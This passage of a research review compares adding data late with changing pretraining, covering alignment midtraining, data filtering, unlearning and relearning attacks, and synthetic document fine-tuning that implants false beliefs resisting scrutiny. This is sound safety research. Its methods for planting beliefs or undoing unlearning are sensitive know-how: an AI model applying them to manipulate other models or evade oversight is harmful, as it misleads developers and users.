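The amount may matter less than this suggests. When Tice and colleagues tested their models during midtraining, misalignment rates usually reached their final level fairly early. They take this as a sign that far fewer documents might have been enough. But they tested base models, where the late effects were unusually large, and these results don't show how much of the effect would have survived post-training.

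Two more models would largely settle the question: one with 0.5 billion tokens of documents spread through all of training, and one with 5.5 billion tokens at the end. The continuation also lacks a replay-only control to measure the effect of raising the learning rate back to three quarters of its pretraining peak. This re-warming might shift a score by a couple of points, which is the size of the gap between the early model and the continuation, but it could not plausibly explain a 44-point drop in a base model.

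### The same amount early and late

Minder and colleagues kept the amount of added text equal. They pretrained 3-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens and inserted short comments into about a tenth of the documents. In each comment, an assistant reflects in the first person on what it has just read, in light of a written constitution. The comments average 53 tokens and total 2.7 billion tokens. One model trained on them throughout pretraining. Another trained on the same comments only in the last stage, while the learning rate fell to zero. Both then received the same fine-tuning on conversations written in that assistant's voice.

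Here late training did much worse on a public set of dilemmas about AI risk. The early model chose the risky action about 18 percentage points less often than a model with no comments, while the late model showed no improvement and was 19 points behind the early one. The early model also ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values, while the late model ranked learning and creativity highest, as did the model with no comments. But on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to comply with harmful requests, the late model matched or slightly beat the early one.

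These results may differ from those of Tice and colleagues because of how closely the training text matched the test. Tice and colleagues' documents describe AI systems facing the same kinds of choice as in the test questions. The comments in Minder and colleagues' corpus never deal with the dilemmas in the test, so the model has to work out what the constitution's principles imply for them. Late training may be enough when the documents cover the situations that matter, but not when the model has to generalise further. Tice and colleagues also tried adding fiction in midtraining, including public-domain novels rewritten to include a kind and steadfast AI companion, but it worked far less well than the targeted documents. They only added the fiction late, so it is unknown whether it would have worked better from the start.

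In the late stage, the model learned to predict only the comments, with the surrounding documents as context, while the early model learned to predict both together. In a separate test at 1.7 billion parameters, Minder and colleagues trained an early model without training it to predict the harmful documents, and its score on following the constitution fell almost to that of the untouched model. This case differs from that of the late model, which had already learned those documents earlier in pretraining. Still, some of the late model's apparent disadvantage may come from separating the comments from the text they comment on.

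The early model's advantage on AI risk also depended on post-training, appearing only when the fine-tuning conversations matched the persona in the comments. Before fine-tuning, the early model was just 2.8 points better than the untouched one. Testing only the base models would therefore have missed most of the effect, whereas in Tice and colleagues' experiment it would have overstated the effects of adding documents late.

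The gap between early and late training also grew with scale. On the AI risk dilemmas, it was about 4 points for models with 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens of pretraining, and 19 points for the larger models. If the gap keeps growing, tests on small models will overstate how well late training works as a substitute in large ones. However, the trend is based on only two scales, with one training run per method at each.

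### Documents about misbehaving AI

Tice and colleagues' documents about misaligned AI had little effect on the base model when they were included throughout training. The rate of misaligned choices rose from 45% to 51% on questions with matching documents and stayed at 40% on the textbook questions. When the documents were added late, in the final continuation, the rates reached 74% and 68%. Late addition therefore overstated the effect of including the documents throughout training several times over on the matching questions, and produced an effect on the textbook questions where there had been none.

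After post-training, the model that saw misaligned documents throughout pretraining chose the misaligned action 26.9% of the time, 8 points less often than the baseline. The two models that saw them only late chose it 10 and 11 points more often than the baseline. A researcher who ran only the final continuation would have concluded that documents about misbehaving AI make the finished assistant worse, even though the one model pretrained on them throughout did better than the baseline.

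The reversal holds under all four system prompts the researchers tried and on both sets of questions, so it does not come from the wording of the test. But all eight comparisons use the same few trained models, so the reversal could still come from something peculiar to one training run.

Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour can make that behaviour easier to target in post-training. They cite *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), which describes models pretrained on mixtures of clean web text and posts from the forum 4chan. Adding more toxic text made the base models more toxic, but it made them less toxic after the researchers steered them away from toxicity, apparently because a model that represents toxicity clearly is easier to steer.

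The scores offer some support for this, but they also suggest that early exposure may not be essential. Under the prompt "You are an AI assistant," post-training lowered the misalignment rate by less than 4 points for the baseline, 24 points for the model trained on misaligned documents throughout, 20 for the model that saw them only in midtraining, and 26 for the model that saw them in the final continuation. The late models ended up above the baseline because they started much higher.

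On this reading, the late documents taught the models what misaligned behaviour looks like and also made them much more inclined to behave that way, and post-training only partly reversed that inclination. More post-training might then bring the late models below the baseline as well. Testing this would take fairly little compute, since it needs no new pretraining.

There are also reasons to doubt that the reversal is real. The model with misaligned documents throughout became much less misaligned in roughly the first 8 billion tokens of midtraining, even though the proportion of misaligned documents had not changed. Tice and colleagues could not explain this and found no obvious mistake in their setup. Part of the baseline's 34.9% score may also reflect confusion. The baseline favoured the first option more than any other model did, and a model that always picks the first option scores 50%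 on this test because the researchers average over both orders. A model trained on 5.5 billion tokens about these dilemmas may understand the questions better, which would lower its score after post-training without making it better behaved.

The difference in amount matters here too. Perhaps 5.5 billion tokens of misaligned documents would help post-training whenever they were added, and 0.5 billion would hurt it. In that case, the effect in the late models had the wrong sign because they had too few documents, rather than because of the timing.

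Adding documents late in training could plausibly have the opposite effect to including them from the start, but the only evidence is one comparison, which has an unexplained feature. That is too little to generalise from, but a study that finds harm from adding harmful text late should still not assume that the same text would do harm if included from the start. Pretraining a pair of small models from scratch would be a sensible check.

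### Filtering out text about AI

Tice and colleagues also pretrained a model on a corpus with most text about AI removed. As a base model, it chose the misaligned action 31% of the time, compared with 45% for the baseline. On the textbook questions, it did so 22% of the time, compared with 40% for the baseline. Post-training reduced the difference between the models to 4 points, or to 10 points under the prompt "You are an AI assistant."

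The blocklist removed more than bad examples, so the result does not isolate the effect of removing them. It dropped any document that named a company such as OpenAI, used a term such as "RLHF", or combined a word such as "robot" with one such as "dangerous". The researchers set it up to catch all 230 of their hand-labelled examples of menacing AI and similar beings, and accepted that it would also remove a great deal of neutral technical writing. The filtered model therefore learned less about AI of every kind. On personality questions addressed to an AI, its answers were closer to random than the baseline's.

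No late version of this experiment exists, but the researchers also added the aligned documents to the filtered corpus at the same three points, which partly repeats their main comparison. After post-training, adding the documents only during midtraining was again the weakest option, at 20.4%. Adding them in the final continuation did better than adding them throughout when the prompt only explained how to answer (11.9% against 15.6%), but worse when the prompt said "You are an AI assistant" (14.5% against 10.6%). A single sentence in the prompt can evidently reverse a difference of about 4 points between early and late, so the 2-point gap on the unfiltered corpus is best treated as a tie.

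### Safety data from the start, or after a delay

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, varied the starting point in smaller steps. They pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens, introducing safety data at the beginning, after 20% of the tokens, or after 60%. Before that point, the models trained only on text rated safe. A fourth model trained only on text rated safe throughout.

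The safety data had three parts. The researchers rewrote harmful web pages to keep the information and explain the danger, turned the worst pages into conversations in which an assistant refuses a request, and inserted a special warning tag throughout harmful text. They then measured how often each model complied with harmful requests.

The best time to introduce the safety data depended on the decoding method, which turns a model's next-token probabilities into text. With ordinary sampling from the ten likeliest tokens, the base models and assistants were safest when the safety data was introduced after 20% or 60% of pretraining. The researchers also tried SafeBeam, which extends ten candidate responses at once and repeatedly drops the half most likely to produce the warning tag next. With SafeBeam, introducing the safety data at the start of pretraining was best.

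Further training changed the order slightly. After fine-tuning on school mathematics, a start at 20% gave the safest results under ordinary sampling, while a start at 0% remained best with SafeBeam. Against suffixes optimised by computer to break a model's refusals, SafeBeam worked better with delayed starts, but timing made no noticeable difference under ordinary sampling.

Sam and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell safe from harmful text using each model's final-layer activations. The classifier did best on models that had the safety data from the beginning, especially with the warning tags. So two models can be similarly safe in ordinary use but represent harm differently, and a decoding method that relies on those representations will reveal the difference. A substitute that passes a behavioural test under one decoding method could therefore fail under another.

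This study also mixes timing with amount, as its authors acknowledge, because starting earlier means more safety data. They point out that more data did not consistently make the models safer, so amount alone can't explain the results. That is correct, but more data and a later start could still both help, with the best results coming from a starting point between the earliest and the latest.

The experiment also differs from the usual substitute, which is a short run of further training on a released model. Even the latest start left 240 billion tokens, or 40% of pretraining, for the safety data. The delayed models had trained only on safe text up to that point, whereas a released model has already trained on the ordinary web. The results show that order matters during pretraining, but they are much weaker evidence of what a short run at the end can achieve.

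Comparisons of the two routes go back at least to *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak and colleagues, 2023), which built human preferences into the pretraining of models with only about 100 million parameters. According to Sam and colleagues' summary, these models produced less toxic text than models that learned the preferences in fine-tuning. This early result suggests that late training may not match early training, but it is hard to infer much about modern assistants from models this small.

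### Single runs and two-way choices

None of these studies repeated its pretraining runs with different random seeds. Each full run took Tice and colleagues about 20,000 GPU-hours, and they chose to test more kinds of data instead. Their error bars show variation between prompt wordings, and Sam and colleagues' show variation between samples from the same model. Neither measures how much a second model trained on the same corpus would differ from the first, so small gaps can't be interpreted, including the one between Tice and colleagues' early model and the final continuation. The difference of almost 19 points between the early and late misaligned models is harder to attribute to chance, but none of the studies measured how much results vary by chance between training runs.

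The tests are also very simple. Tice and colleagues checked their questions on GPT-5.2, a much stronger model from OpenAI. It picked the misaligned option less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, honest and harmless, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would, so the right answer is obvious to a capable model. A low score from a small model shows that it associates an AI assistant with the good option, but not what it would do halfway through a long task without two labelled choices. Minder and colleagues likewise measured their models' values by the probabilities the models gave to fixed answers, because models of this size often hedge or refuse when they write freely.

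Post-training is the other weak point, because it changed the results so much. The safety examples Tice and colleagues used mostly concern misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, and few concern an AI deceiving its developers or seeking power. They think this mismatch explains why some of their best base models got worse in post-training. More elaborate post-training could preserve or erase the effects of documents added late. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) cites one study in which these effects lasted through reinforcement learning and another in which they tended to disappear when the model was trained to reason.

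## Knowledge and skills added early, added late or filtered out

Knowledge and skills are easier to measure than values. Researchers can mark a chemistry answer right or wrong, and they can use a model's loss on chemistry text (its average error in predicting the next token) to detect differences too small to show up in a choice between two actions. In these experiments, adding text late in training usually gives results close to adding it early. When the goal is to remove the effects of text, late training can make a model's outputs match those of a model that never saw it, but much of what the model learned from that text stays in its weights.

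### Specialised text in pretraining, or only in fine-tuning

Baek, Maini and colleagues (2026), in *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, pretrained billion-parameter models on 200 billion tokens each. One model trained only on general web text. For the others, between 0.1% and 5% of the tokens came from a specialised set of about 300 million tokens, which held either symbolic music notation, chemistry or mathematical proofs. At 5%, a model went through its set about 33 times. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the specialised set alone, stopping when loss on held-out text from that set no longer fell.

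The fine-tuned general model corresponds to M*, and the others correspond to M′ followed by the same kind of fine-tuning. The others trained on the specialised text for longer in total, but the general model was fine-tuned until further passes over that text stopped helping.

Mixing the text in early lowered the final loss by 2.0% for music, 1.5% for proofs and 0.8% for chemistry. Loss falls so slowly with extra training that even these small reductions would otherwise take a lot of compute. With early mixing, a model matched the best result from fine-tuning alone using 1.75 times fewer pretraining tokens for music, 1.56 times fewer for proofs and 1.40 times fewer for chemistry. Accuracy on multiple-choice tests rose by up to 6 percentage points in mathematics and 4 in music theory. A researcher who used M* to predict the effect of adding these texts would have correctly predicted a gain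 but underestimated its size.

Baek and colleagues attribute the gap to the size of the updates each model needs during fine-tuning. A general model starts with a high loss on music, so it needs large updates, which disturb what it learned from other text. A model already trained on music needs smaller updates and forgets less. The two models had similar loss on general text at the end of pretraining, and the difference appeared only during fine-tuning.

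Overfitting is the other part of the explanation. When a model trains only on the specialised set, its loss on held-out text starts to rise after about five passes. During pretraining, the surrounding web text makes the set harder to memorise, so the model can go through it many more times. The model that had seen the music 33 times in pretraining overfitted less during fine-tuning than the one seeing it for the first time.

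This doesn't seem to be the full explanation, because replay data puts general text back into the late stage and yet helps less than the explanation predicts. Baek and colleagues tried replay at 10% and 20% of the fine-tuning mixture. At 10% it improved the general model, but that model still did clearly worse than one with early music data and no replay. They don't know why. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) also reports that moving some of the specialised data earlier gave a further gain over replay alone in two of three domains. That study used one continuous learning-rate schedule for both stages, so re-warming cannot account for the difference.

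*The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) comes from DatologyAI, which supplied Arcee's training data. The company sells data curation, so it stands to gain if developers conclude that fine-tuning a finished model is not enough. Its summary of the paper also overstates one result. Adding proofs early closed 133% of the gap in loss between standard models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, so the smaller model ended ahead by a third of that gap. DatologyAI describes this as beating the larger model by 33%. The experiments look sound, though, and the researchers tuned the learning rate and the number of passes for the fine-tuning-only models too.

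### When early text helps most

Adding text early helps more when the general corpus contains little like it. Baek and colleagues trained small models to translate English into Japanese and varied the share of ordinary Japanese text in the pretraining corpus. As that share fell from 10% to 0.1%, the benefit of including translated sentence pairs early rose from about 2% to 5%. This may help explain why adding documents late worked so well for Tice and colleagues, whose baseline corpus already contained a lot of text about AI, and less well for Minder and colleagues, whose first-person comments resemble little of the text on the web. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure of this.

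With a much smaller dataset, late mixing can do better. Baek and colleagues cut the music to 30 million tokens, took the general model after 180 billion tokens of pretraining, and made music 1% of the last 20 billion. This resembles midtraining more than fine-tuning on the music alone would. After fine-tuning, the model did better than those that had the same music mixed in from the start. Repetition doesn't fully explain the difference, because the late mixture makes about seven passes over the music, as does one of the early mixtures they tried, with music at 0.1% throughout pretraining.

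The best share also depends on the length of pretraining. If T is the number of pretraining tokens and δ the share of specialised text, Baek and colleagues model the loss on held-out specialised text, before fine-tuning, as

L(T, δ) = A·T^b(δ) + C(δ) + G(δ)·T^g(δ).

The first two terms describe the loss on the specialised training text, which falls during training because b is negative. The last term is the gap between training and held-out loss, which grows with repetition when δ is large enough to make g positive. Each exponent is a weighted average of a value for specialised text and a value for general text, with weights δ and 1 − δ, so raising the share of specialised text speeds up both learning and overfitting. In the music experiments, a share of 10% was best below 30 billion tokens, but 2% was best beyond 240 billion.

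Modern pretraining runs are about a hundred times longer than that. In a run of 25 trillion tokens, giving a 300-million-token set a 2% share would repeat it almost 1,700 times. Adding the set early would make sense only with a far smaller share or far more text, and we can't infer from these experiments how large the advantage would then be.

The advantage of adding music data early grew with model size, up to the largest model tested, at 3 billion parameters. Baek and colleagues suspect that larger models overfit a small dataset more easily during fine-tuning. If so, researchers working with models of 30 billion parameters or more should avoid many passes over a small dataset. Synthetic document fine-tuning already avoids much of this problem, so its disadvantage may be smaller than the one measured for music.

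### Reasoning taught during pretraining

A model might catch up on facts late but still lack skills it would have built up over a whole training run. *Front-Loading Reasoning* (Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 8-billion-parameter models pretrained on a trillion tokens. The baseline was trained only on a general corpus of web pages, mathematics and code. For the other three models, a fifth of the tokens (about 200 billion) were questions with worked answers. All four models then went through supervised fine-tuning on reasoning examples.

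The fine-tuned baseline averaged 26.6% on tests of mathematics, science, code and instruction-following. Doubling its fine-tuning data raised this to 34.0%, still below the weakest model with reasoning in pretraining (37.3%) and far below the best (51.0%). The researchers also trained the baseline and the best model with reinforcement learning, a kind of post-training that the experiments on AI-related documents did not include. The best model kept its advantage, averaging 56.7% on a similar set of tests against the baseline's 37.9%.

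Akter and colleagues conclude that later fine-tuning cannot make up for a lack of reasoning data in pretraining. However, the baseline with doubled fine-tuning partly caught up, which the averages don't show. It slightly outscored the weakest of the other three models on science (40.7% against 40.0%) and came within 3 points in mathematics, but it stayed 10 points behind on code, and its instruction-following got worse.

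The late training was also smaller. Even if all 4.8 million fine-tuning examples had filled the limit of about 32,000 tokens, doubling them would have added less than 160 billion tokens, and the real figure is probably much lower. The Olmo 3 developers used some of their reasoning data for next-token training between pretraining and fine-tuning, but Akter and colleagues did not try this. Their results are good evidence that ordinary fine-tuning is a poor substitute for reasoning data in pretraining, but do not show whether a midtraining stage of 200 billion tokens would do better.

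One of their comparisons supports measuring fidelity only after post-training. Two models had nearly identical average scores at the end of pretraining (64.1%), although one had also trained on a small set of high-quality reasoning examples. After the same fine-tuning, that model scored 51.0% and the other 46.7%, so comparing only the base models' average scores would have missed the benefit of the extra data.

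Some data seem to help only if they come early. In *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* (2026), training on abstract data (not natural language) produced lasting gains when it came before pretraining on language, and smaller gains when it came partway through. When it came afterwards, it did not improve average question-answering performance, even at the best learning rate tried. This is probably because such data contain few facts worth recalling and help mainly by changing how the model learns from later text, and most of that learning is over by the end of pretraining.

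The same could be true of documents meant to shape how a model interprets everything it reads afterwards. Adding them to a released base model can still influence post-training, but it is too late to change how the model learned from trillions of tokens of web text.

### Filtering against later suppression

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models with and without text on potentially dangerous areas of biology. They trained each model on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on a final 50 billion that included more scientific and instructional material. They tested the models with public questions about mostly harmless background knowledge, which served as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

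The filter started with a list of about 6,000 technical terms. The strict version removed every document containing at least two of them, about 8% of the web documents. The lenient version sent those documents to a small classifier and kept the ones that appeared harmless. On the version of the test that did not show the model the answer options together, the unfiltered model scored 36% and the filtered models scored between 24% and 27%. Random guessing would score 25%. Scores on general tests barely changed.

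Varying the filter's strictness separately in the two stages made little difference. Averaged over two forms of the test, all four combinations scored between 29.9% and 31.0%, compared with 39.7% for the unfiltered model. The researchers never filtered only the last stage, which is closest to what someone with a released model can do. But they published the unfiltered model's checkpoint at 500 billion tokens, so another group could train it through a filtered final stage with about a tenth of the compute of a full run. That would show how much a model forgets when it stops seeing the relevant text.

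O'Brien and colleagues also tried to suppress the knowledge in the finished, unfiltered model with circuit breaking. This training method scrambles the model's internal activations on text about the unwanted subject and keeps its activations on other text about the same. On ordinary questions, circuit breaking and filtering worked about equally well.

After further training on 300 million tokens of relevant biology text, the filtered models still had less knowledge of the subject than the unfiltered model. They withstood more than ten times as much of this training as the suppressed models did. Suppression wore off quickly even when the further training was unrelated to biology.

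This is a serious problem for a researcher who wants to imitate the effect of filtering a corpus. If the researcher suppresses knowledge or a skill in a base model, post-training may restore it, even though the post-training data is mostly about other subjects. Suppressing it in the finished assistant avoids that, but any later fine-tuning experiment could still undo the suppression.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried to overwrite knowledge with synthetic documents. They had a language model rewrite biology papers with false content, then mixed the results into the last stage of training for models whose data had already been filtered. This gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone, and often raised the models' scores on the test. They suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better. Each document was also written separately, without a shared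 universe context, so the failure is better evidence against overwriting with uncoordinated documents than against using a consistent set.

### How larger models respond to unlearning

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, studied how these comparisons change with model size by filtering ordinary medical knowledge out of the training data for models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, removing medical documents left a model as bad at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about 30 times less compute. Hiding individual medical words and passages wherever they appeared raised this figure to 7,000, so the two filters define very different versions of M′.

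The researchers also applied an unlearning method to the unfiltered model, pushing its activations on medical text in a random direction. Immediately afterwards, the unlearned model predicted medical text much worse than the filtered models did. But when they trained the 1.8-billion-parameter models on medical text again, the unlearned model was the first to return to the unfiltered model's level, using one-thirteenth as many tokens as the model trained with medical passages hidden.

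The advantage over document filtering was much smaller, at 1.5 times fewer tokens. On this measure, unlearning was a passable substitute for removing medical documents from the corpus, but a poor one for removing medical text. Larger models recovered from unlearning with relatively less training, and the gap between unlearning and filtering widened with size. Both trends are discouraging for work on models 20 to 200 times larger.

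Filtering also changed what the models learned from post-training. When Rathi and Radford trained their largest models to refuse medical questions but answer ordinary ones, the model with medical passages hidden learned the distinction better than the unfiltered model. The model trained without medical documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. To match filtering, a researcher who removes medical knowledge late would have to reproduce this effect on refusal training as well as the lack of knowledge.

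### Matching the outputs of a model that never learned

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, show why a late-trained model can pass a behavioural test and still differ from M′. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and another on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's predictions on both Korean and English text until the two gave almost the same outputs, which is the best result one could expect from any unlearning method that works on outputs.

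When the researchers trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. They also trained a new network, starting from random weights, to copy the English-only model's predictions. This network learned Korean about as slowly as the model it had copied. The outputs contained almost no trace of Korean, so the formerly bilingual model's head start must have come from its old weights. The same thing happened with models that had learned multiplication and division.

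Lee and colleagues turned this into a method for removal. They suppress the unwanted ability, damage the weights, and then repair the model by training it to copy the suppressed version's outputs. The damaged weights are

θ_damaged = (1 − α)·θ_suppressed + α·β·N,

where N is a set of random weights, β sets the scale of the noise, and α runs from 0 (no damage) to 1 (none of the old weights left). More damage removes more of the hidden ability but takes more compute to repair. At its strongest setting, the method resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, for 60% to 80% of the compute. It also needs labels for only about 0.01% of the pretraining data, which is a real advantage when nobody can sort the corpus. But it saves at most 40%, which is little help to a group that cannot afford pretraining in the first place.

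Unlearning methods have improved since then, though they haven't closed the gap. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) compares methods at equal levels of forgetting, which is fairer than comparing them at different starting levels. Its proposed addition reduced, but did not eliminate, the knowledge that later training brought back. According to *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026), common tests may greatly overestimate forgetting, because a model can stop answering questions phrased in certain ways and still retain the facts. Training on a broader range of questions improved all but one of the methods tested.

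Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, look for retained knowledge in a model's activations. They record the activations for a question about a subject, such as Harry Potter, and subtract those for the same question with the identifying names removed. These differences point in similar directions across questions when the model has learned about the subject, but scatter when the subject is an author invented for a benchmark. The main measures of scatter separated the two kinds of subject in all ten models tested, which had 7 to 14 billion parameters.

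The activation measures were less decisive after unlearning. More scatter correlated with less recovery of the knowledge from examples in the prompt (about −0.5), but the correlation could be reversed for other ways of recovering it. Peleg and colleagues say that the ideal reference would be a model pretrained without the subject, which they consider too expensive. O'Brien and colleagues' models, released publicly by the non-profit research group EleutherAI, come close to that for one area of biology. EleutherAI's summary of *Deep Ignorance* suggests using them to compare unlearning with filtering. Running the activation measures on these models would show whether an unlearned model resembles one that never learned the material.

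Developers could also prepare during pretraining to remove knowledge later. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) restricts which weights can change when a model trains on text about a chosen subject, so that most of the knowledge ends up in weights set aside for it. Deleting those weights then removes the knowledge much more cleanly. When the labels were imperfect, this method removed biology knowledge from a model trained on Wikipedia better than filtering did. It only works for subjects that the developer chose before pretraining, so it can't help with most of the models available for download today.

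### Which changes can wait until the end

Adding factual text late in training has fairly similar effects to including it from the start, especially when the documents are plentiful and varied and the general corpus already covers related subjects. The same should be true of upweighting. Timing matters more for skills that build on one another, and data that help mainly by shaping later learning may not be useful if added late.

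Knowledge is harder to remove from a trained model than to add, unless the researcher cares only about the model's immediate outputs. Unlearning may be good enough for studying how users would experience a model that can't answer medical questions, but it is a poor choice for studying how quickly that model would learn medicine or how reinforcement learning would change it. Downweighting has the same problem to a lesser degree.

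Filtering a corpus may keep a model from acquiring knowledge much more reliably than it prevents bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small share of documents, whereas a model can be toxic or try to comply with a harmful request without knowing anything precise. Tice and colleagues' model, trained without text about AI, fits this pattern because it lost most of its advantage in post-training. In such cases, a model trained late might match M′ only because neither differs much from M.

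Researchers can study some questions about removing text by adding it instead. They would start from a model trained without the text, add it late, and treat the change in the model as an estimate of the text's effect. Nothing has to be unlearned, but the estimate has all the weaknesses of late addition. Models trained without the text are also hard to find at a useful size. EleutherAI notes that some developers, including OpenAI for its gpt-oss models, report filtering their data for safety, but that none of them describe how they filtered it or how much they removed.

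## How deeply implanted beliefs are held

The models compared in the last two sections had at most 8 billion parameters. For larger models, researchers have instead implanted a false fact late in training and checked whether the model treats it like the facts it learned in pretraining. None of them pretrained a second model on a corpus containing the false fact, so there is no M′ to compare with. Their studies can still show whether late training produces anything that behaves like ordinary knowledge.

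### What counts as believing a fact

Wang and colleagues treat a model as believing a claim if it behaves consistently with that claim in a wide range of contexts. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku (a small Anthropic model) and several other models on 40,000 documents per fact. Most of their tests were direct questions. In the hardest test, the model read descriptions of the true world and the false one, and had to say which was more likely.

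The models accepted all but the most implausible claims, but their answers depended on the question. After training on documents in which gravity follows an inverse cube law (the real law is an inverse square), Haiku used the cube law to solve a physics problem but picked the true law when shown both descriptions.

Slocum and colleagues therefore built a broader set of tests for what they call belief depth. A deeply held belief affects tasks where the fact matters only indirectly, survives scrutiny and argument, and resembles true statements in the model's internal activations.

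The researchers implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. Nine were egregious, such as honeybees breaking the sound barrier, and five were subtle, such as Roman concrete repairing itself with methane from the air. Five concerned events shortly before the end of the model's training data, and five concerned events after it. Another model judged whether each answer fitted the false version or the true one. The researchers generally left out answers that did not clearly fit either, so most of the scores are shares of the clear answers.

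The researchers compared synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) with two methods that use less compute, prompting and direct editing. For prompting, Claude wrote 20 system prompts meant to be as convincing as possible, and the researchers used the best one for each fact. For direct editing, they used AlphaEdit, which changes the weights of a single layer to link a subject to a new object, such as "the optimal temperature for baking cakes" to 450°F instead of 350°F.

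### One false fact through the tests

One of the egregious facts, for example, was a false cake temperature. To test whether the belief spread, the researchers asked the model questions that didn't mention this temperature. They had it write code for a smart oven, describe temperature safety rules in commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long ovens last and therefore on how hot they run.

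Across the 24 facts, SDF and prompting both led models to use the false fact in tasks like these, though in the practical tasks they did so less often for egregious facts. Direct editing mostly failed. The SDF models also gave the same answers when the researchers asked direct questions in Spanish, Russian, Arabic or Korean, although the training documents were all in English.

In the second group of tests, the researchers challenged the belief. They told the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should reason from first principles. They asked it to find the errors in a passage that assumed the false fact, and had a second model argue against the fact over four turns. They also implanted six of the facts, including the cake temperature, in Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons before it answers. In one trace it noted that 350°F is the common advice, reasoned for nearly 1,000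 tokens, and settled on 450°F.

Longer reasoning made almost no difference on average, and the model changed its position partway through at most 10% of the time. But Slocum and colleagues stopped at 1,200 tokens, which is short by the standards of current models, because Qwen only repeated itself beyond that. They also suggest that existing reasoning training may give models no incentive to question what they already believe, which could change.

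For the third part, the researchers trained a truth probe, a linear classifier that uses a model's activations to tell true statements from false ones. They trained it on statements about ordinary subjects, then applied it to statements about the implanted facts. An implanted belief passed if the probe classified the false statement as true and the true one as false. Beliefs implanted by either SDF or prompting usually passed, except those about the most egregious facts.

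Slocum and colleagues also used a stricter, adversarial probe, whose training examples included implanted facts. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a single 8-billion-parameter Llama model and added 20 subjects on which they had implanted nothing. They trained a probe on 59 of these 60 subjects and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each subject. If the probe still detects a false fact on the omitted subject, the model's activations contain a general signal that separates implanted falsehoods from truths. The probe detected most of the false facts. It missed all those about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about events shortly before, so only quite plausible facts escaped detection.

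### Prompting, editing and pretending

Prompting implanted false beliefs about as well as SDF until someone challenged them. In August 2022, Kansas voters rejected an amendment that would have removed abortion protections from the state constitution, with 59% against. In the implanted version, it passed by 52% to 48%. The SDF and prompted models both gave the false result when asked directly. After the warning about false fine-tuning, only the prompted model went back to the true result. When asked to find the error in a passage containing the false result, the prompted model found it, but the SDF model raised a confused objection to a detail about the resulting abortion ban, then repeated that the amendment had passed.

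Direct editing did poorly because each edit needs a short subject and a short object, and a story about an election doesn't divide neatly into such pairs. The model can't connect the separate claims if the edits leave out the context, but including it attaches the new answer to the whole phrase instead of the subject. Making many differently worded edits for each claim did not help.

SDF models might be playing along with the documents without believing them. To test this, Slocum and colleagues told a model without SDF training to pretend that a false fact was true. It did well on many of the tests. But when a wrong answer would have caused someone real harm, it abandoned subtle false facts and false facts about past events much more often than the SDF model did. This is reasonable evidence that SDF does more than teach a model to play a role.

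Authoritative evidence weakened the implanted beliefs. When a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the truth, SDF models often accepted it. However, the original model was about as willing to accept a detailed false account, even though it had learned the truth in pretraining, so this susceptibility is general and not a sign that the implanted beliefs are shallow. It still matters for experiments with agents, because a model with web access may lose an implanted belief partway through a task.

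### Plausibility and model size

Less plausible facts scored lower on nearly every test. SDF models would use an egregious fact in an answer but then call it false when asked to criticise a passage about it. When Slocum and colleagues put full descriptions of the true and false worlds side by side, neither prompting nor SDF produced much belief in the egregious facts.

The good results for events after the end of the training data should be treated with some caution. The researchers chose newsworthy events, which tend to be surprising, and in the false versions the surprising event often didn't happen. The original model already favoured many of these false versions, so in those cases a high score partly reflects what the model would have answered without the added training.

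Slocum and colleagues repeated the experiment with six facts on Llama, Gemma and Qwen models of 1 to 72 billion parameters, and larger models believed the facts at least as firmly as smaller ones. They had developed the method on Llama 70B, and some other model families scored about 20% lower on the harder questions. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models could only be fine-tuned on conversations, so the researchers used synthetic conversations instead of documents, and the largest model showed the strongest belief. These results are encouraging for work on models of 30 billion parameters or more, though today's best models are far more capable than any of those tested.

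Most claims a safety researcher would want to add to a corpus, such as that AI systems usually stop when asked, are closer in plausibility to the subtle facts than to the cubic law of gravity. But these claims are also less like isolated facts. Slocum and colleagues note that they did not test values or large systems of connected beliefs, which many safety applications would need.

### Documents that come with a denial

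Slocum and colleagues also put a disclaimer at the top of every document. The short version described the document as synthetic and inserted into the training data to make models believe something false. A longer version also listed the false claims. Both weakened belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on the more plausible ones. When asked, the original model easily recognised from the disclaimer that the documents were untrustworthy, but it didn't apply this while learning from them.

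An instruction to pretend worked much better. The researchers trained a model on conversations whose system prompt listed the false facts and told the model to act as if they were true. When they removed the prompt, the model did not believe the facts. The same instruction at the top of plain documents prevented belief only in the egregious facts, although it weakened belief in the others on the hardest test. The researchers suspect that the instruction makes the model learn the facts as part of a role, so its ordinary answers don't change.

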